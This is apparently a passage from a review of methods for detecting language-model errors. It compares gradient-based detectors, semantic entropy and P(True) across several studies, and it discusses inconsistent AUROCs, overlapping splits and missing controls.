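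The combination also had an advantage over the baselines, because the logistic regression that turned scores into predictions received two scores for the combination and one for every other method. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge this, but they don't test output variance with P(True) or semantic entropy. Either pair might have done as well. The gradient norm and P(True) are only weakly related (rank correlation about −0.2), so they might also work well together.

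The averages hide large differences between models. For Phi-4, the gradient norm was the best single score on TruthfulQA, at 0.63, and the worst on TriviaQA, at 0.42. A result below 0.5 is unexpected because the regression had learned from training answers whether a high norm meant an error. The relationship between norm and error was evidently too weak to carry over to new questions, even for the same model, and it didn't carry over to other models either.

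Some of the reported statistical significance is probably overstated. Grünefeld and colleagues compared detectors across ten random splits of the same questions and treated the ten results as independent. The splits overlap heavily, so the p-values are too small. Some test sets were also small. Phi-4 had 455 usable TruthfulQA answers, and holding out a fifth leaves 91 for testing.

Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference between the question sets to what each one tests. On TruthfulQA, a popular answer competes with the true one, and plausible sets of weights might favour either. On TriviaQA, a model may have memorised a wrong fact, with nothing in its weights favouring another answer. If they are right, the gradient norm fails on the errors that matter most here. The evidence is thin, because the gains are only a few hundredths and the models behave so differently.

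### The same baseline across papers

Semantic entropy appears in many papers, so comparing its TriviaQA scores gives a rough idea of how much results depend on the set-up. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports some of the highest scores.

| Study | Models | Labels | Semantic entropy's AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues | four, 1 to 14 billion parameters | LLM judge | 0.51 to 0.58 |
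| Liew and colleagues | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B | BERTScore | 0.71 to 0.77 |
| Liew and colleagues | the same three | F1 | 0.72 to 0.78 |
| Kamat and colleagues | eleven, 1 to 12 billion parameters | LLM judge | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE | 0.77 |
| Janiak and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 0.83 |
| Phillips and colleagues | four, 3 to 8 billion parameters | LLM judge | 0.75 to 0.88 |
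| *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* | several, including Llama-3.1-8B | LLM judge | 0.80 to 0.89 |

Some of the variation in scores comes from the model being tested. Phillips and colleagues tested four models the same way, and their scores differed by as much as 0.13. In tests by Liew and colleagues, semantic entropy scored 0.77 on Mistral-7B but about 0.60 on the two Qwen models.

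The method used to label answers as correct accounts for less of the difference. Switching from ROUGE to a judge raised the score by 0.06 in the study by Janiak and colleagues. In the EPGS study, switching from BERTScore to F1 raised it by 0.07 for Llama-2, 0.01 for Llama-3 and almost nothing for Mistral. The version of the formula hardly matters on this question set, where *Embedding Semantic Entropy* reports 0.787 for the version with probabilities and 0.788 for the discrete one.

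None of this explains the lowest scores. Grünefeld and colleagues got 0.51 and Phillips and colleagues got 0.88, though both tested Llama-3.2-3B with ten samples and an LLM judge. Grünefeld's group compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, but that seems unlikely to reduce a good detector to chance. The prompts, answer lengths or grouping step may have differed, or the baseline may have been faulty.

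That difference of 0.37 is larger than any lead over semantic entropy that the three gradient studies report on TriviaQA, the largest being 0.23 for EPGS on Qwen2.5-14B. AUROCs from different papers therefore can't be compared. For example, EPGS scored 0.81 for Llama-3-8B with BERTScore labels, which is higher than the 0.71 for semantic entropy in the same paper but lower than the 0.83 that Janiak and colleagues measured for semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B with labels from a judge.

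### Why the three studies disagree

The gradient results disagree less when each score is compared with semantic entropy from the same experiment. Two of the studies used versions of Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA. In the first, EPGS scored 0.76 and semantic entropy 0.71; in the second, the gradient norm scored 0.60 and semantic entropy 0.56. The gradient detector was ahead by about 0.05 in one and 0.04 in the other, so most of the 0.16 gap between the two gradient scores comes from something that affected both kinds of detector.

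This doesn't hold for every model. On Phi-4, the gradient norm trailed semantic entropy by 0.13, and EPGS never fell behind by that much. The methods themselves also differ in ways that should favour EPGS:

- Liew and colleagues differentiate the loss. Grünefeld and colleagues differentiate the probability, so their score can miss wild guesses.
- EPGS counts only the words that name the entity. The gradient norm averages over every token, including predictable ones.

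Unlike both, Grad Detect learns from labelled answers. Its lead is therefore not evidence that a gradient score works without labels, and the gradient norm's failure doesn't count against Grad Detect.

The studies disagree about P(True) as well as about gradient detectors. P(True) was the best detector on TriviaQA for Grünefeld and colleagues, at 0.69, but middling for Liew and colleagues. When Kamat and colleagues asked models whether they were right, the models said yes to about 78% of questions, and the results were barely better than guessing. Performance probably depends heavily on how the request is worded and on whether the detector uses the probability of "true" or just a yes or no.

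### Which controls each study used

The table checks the three studies against the controls that a fair comparison needs.

| Control | EPGS | Grad Detect | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from an LLM judge | no | yes | yes |
| Confident answers tested separately | yes, number not stated | no | no |
| Separate test questions | not needed, no training | not described | yes |
| Trained probe as a rival | no | last layer only | no |
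| Answer length as a rival | no | no | no |
| Question-only baseline | no | no | no |
| Undisturbed gradient alone | no | does not apply | is the method itself |
| Test at equal confidence | no | no | partly, by adding the norm to output variance |
| Confidence intervals or similar | no | no | yes |

The studies' results can't be combined to compare all the detectors on confident errors. The study with a confident subset didn't include a trained probe or an LLM judge, and the study with a probe had no confident subset. Grünefeld and colleagues came closest to a test at equal confidence, but they ran it on all answers.

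Like EPGS, the six methods it was compared with work without labelled answers, so the comparison among them is fair. But it leaves out a probe trained on labelled answers, so it doesn't show whether someone who can label a thousand answers should use gradients.

No study compares one gradient detector with another. The studies of EPGS, Grad Detect and the gradient norm also leave out the earlier classifier trained on embedding and gradient features, which had state-of-the-art results on hallucination benchmarks according to Alansari and Luqman. No independent group appears to have published a replication of any of the three.
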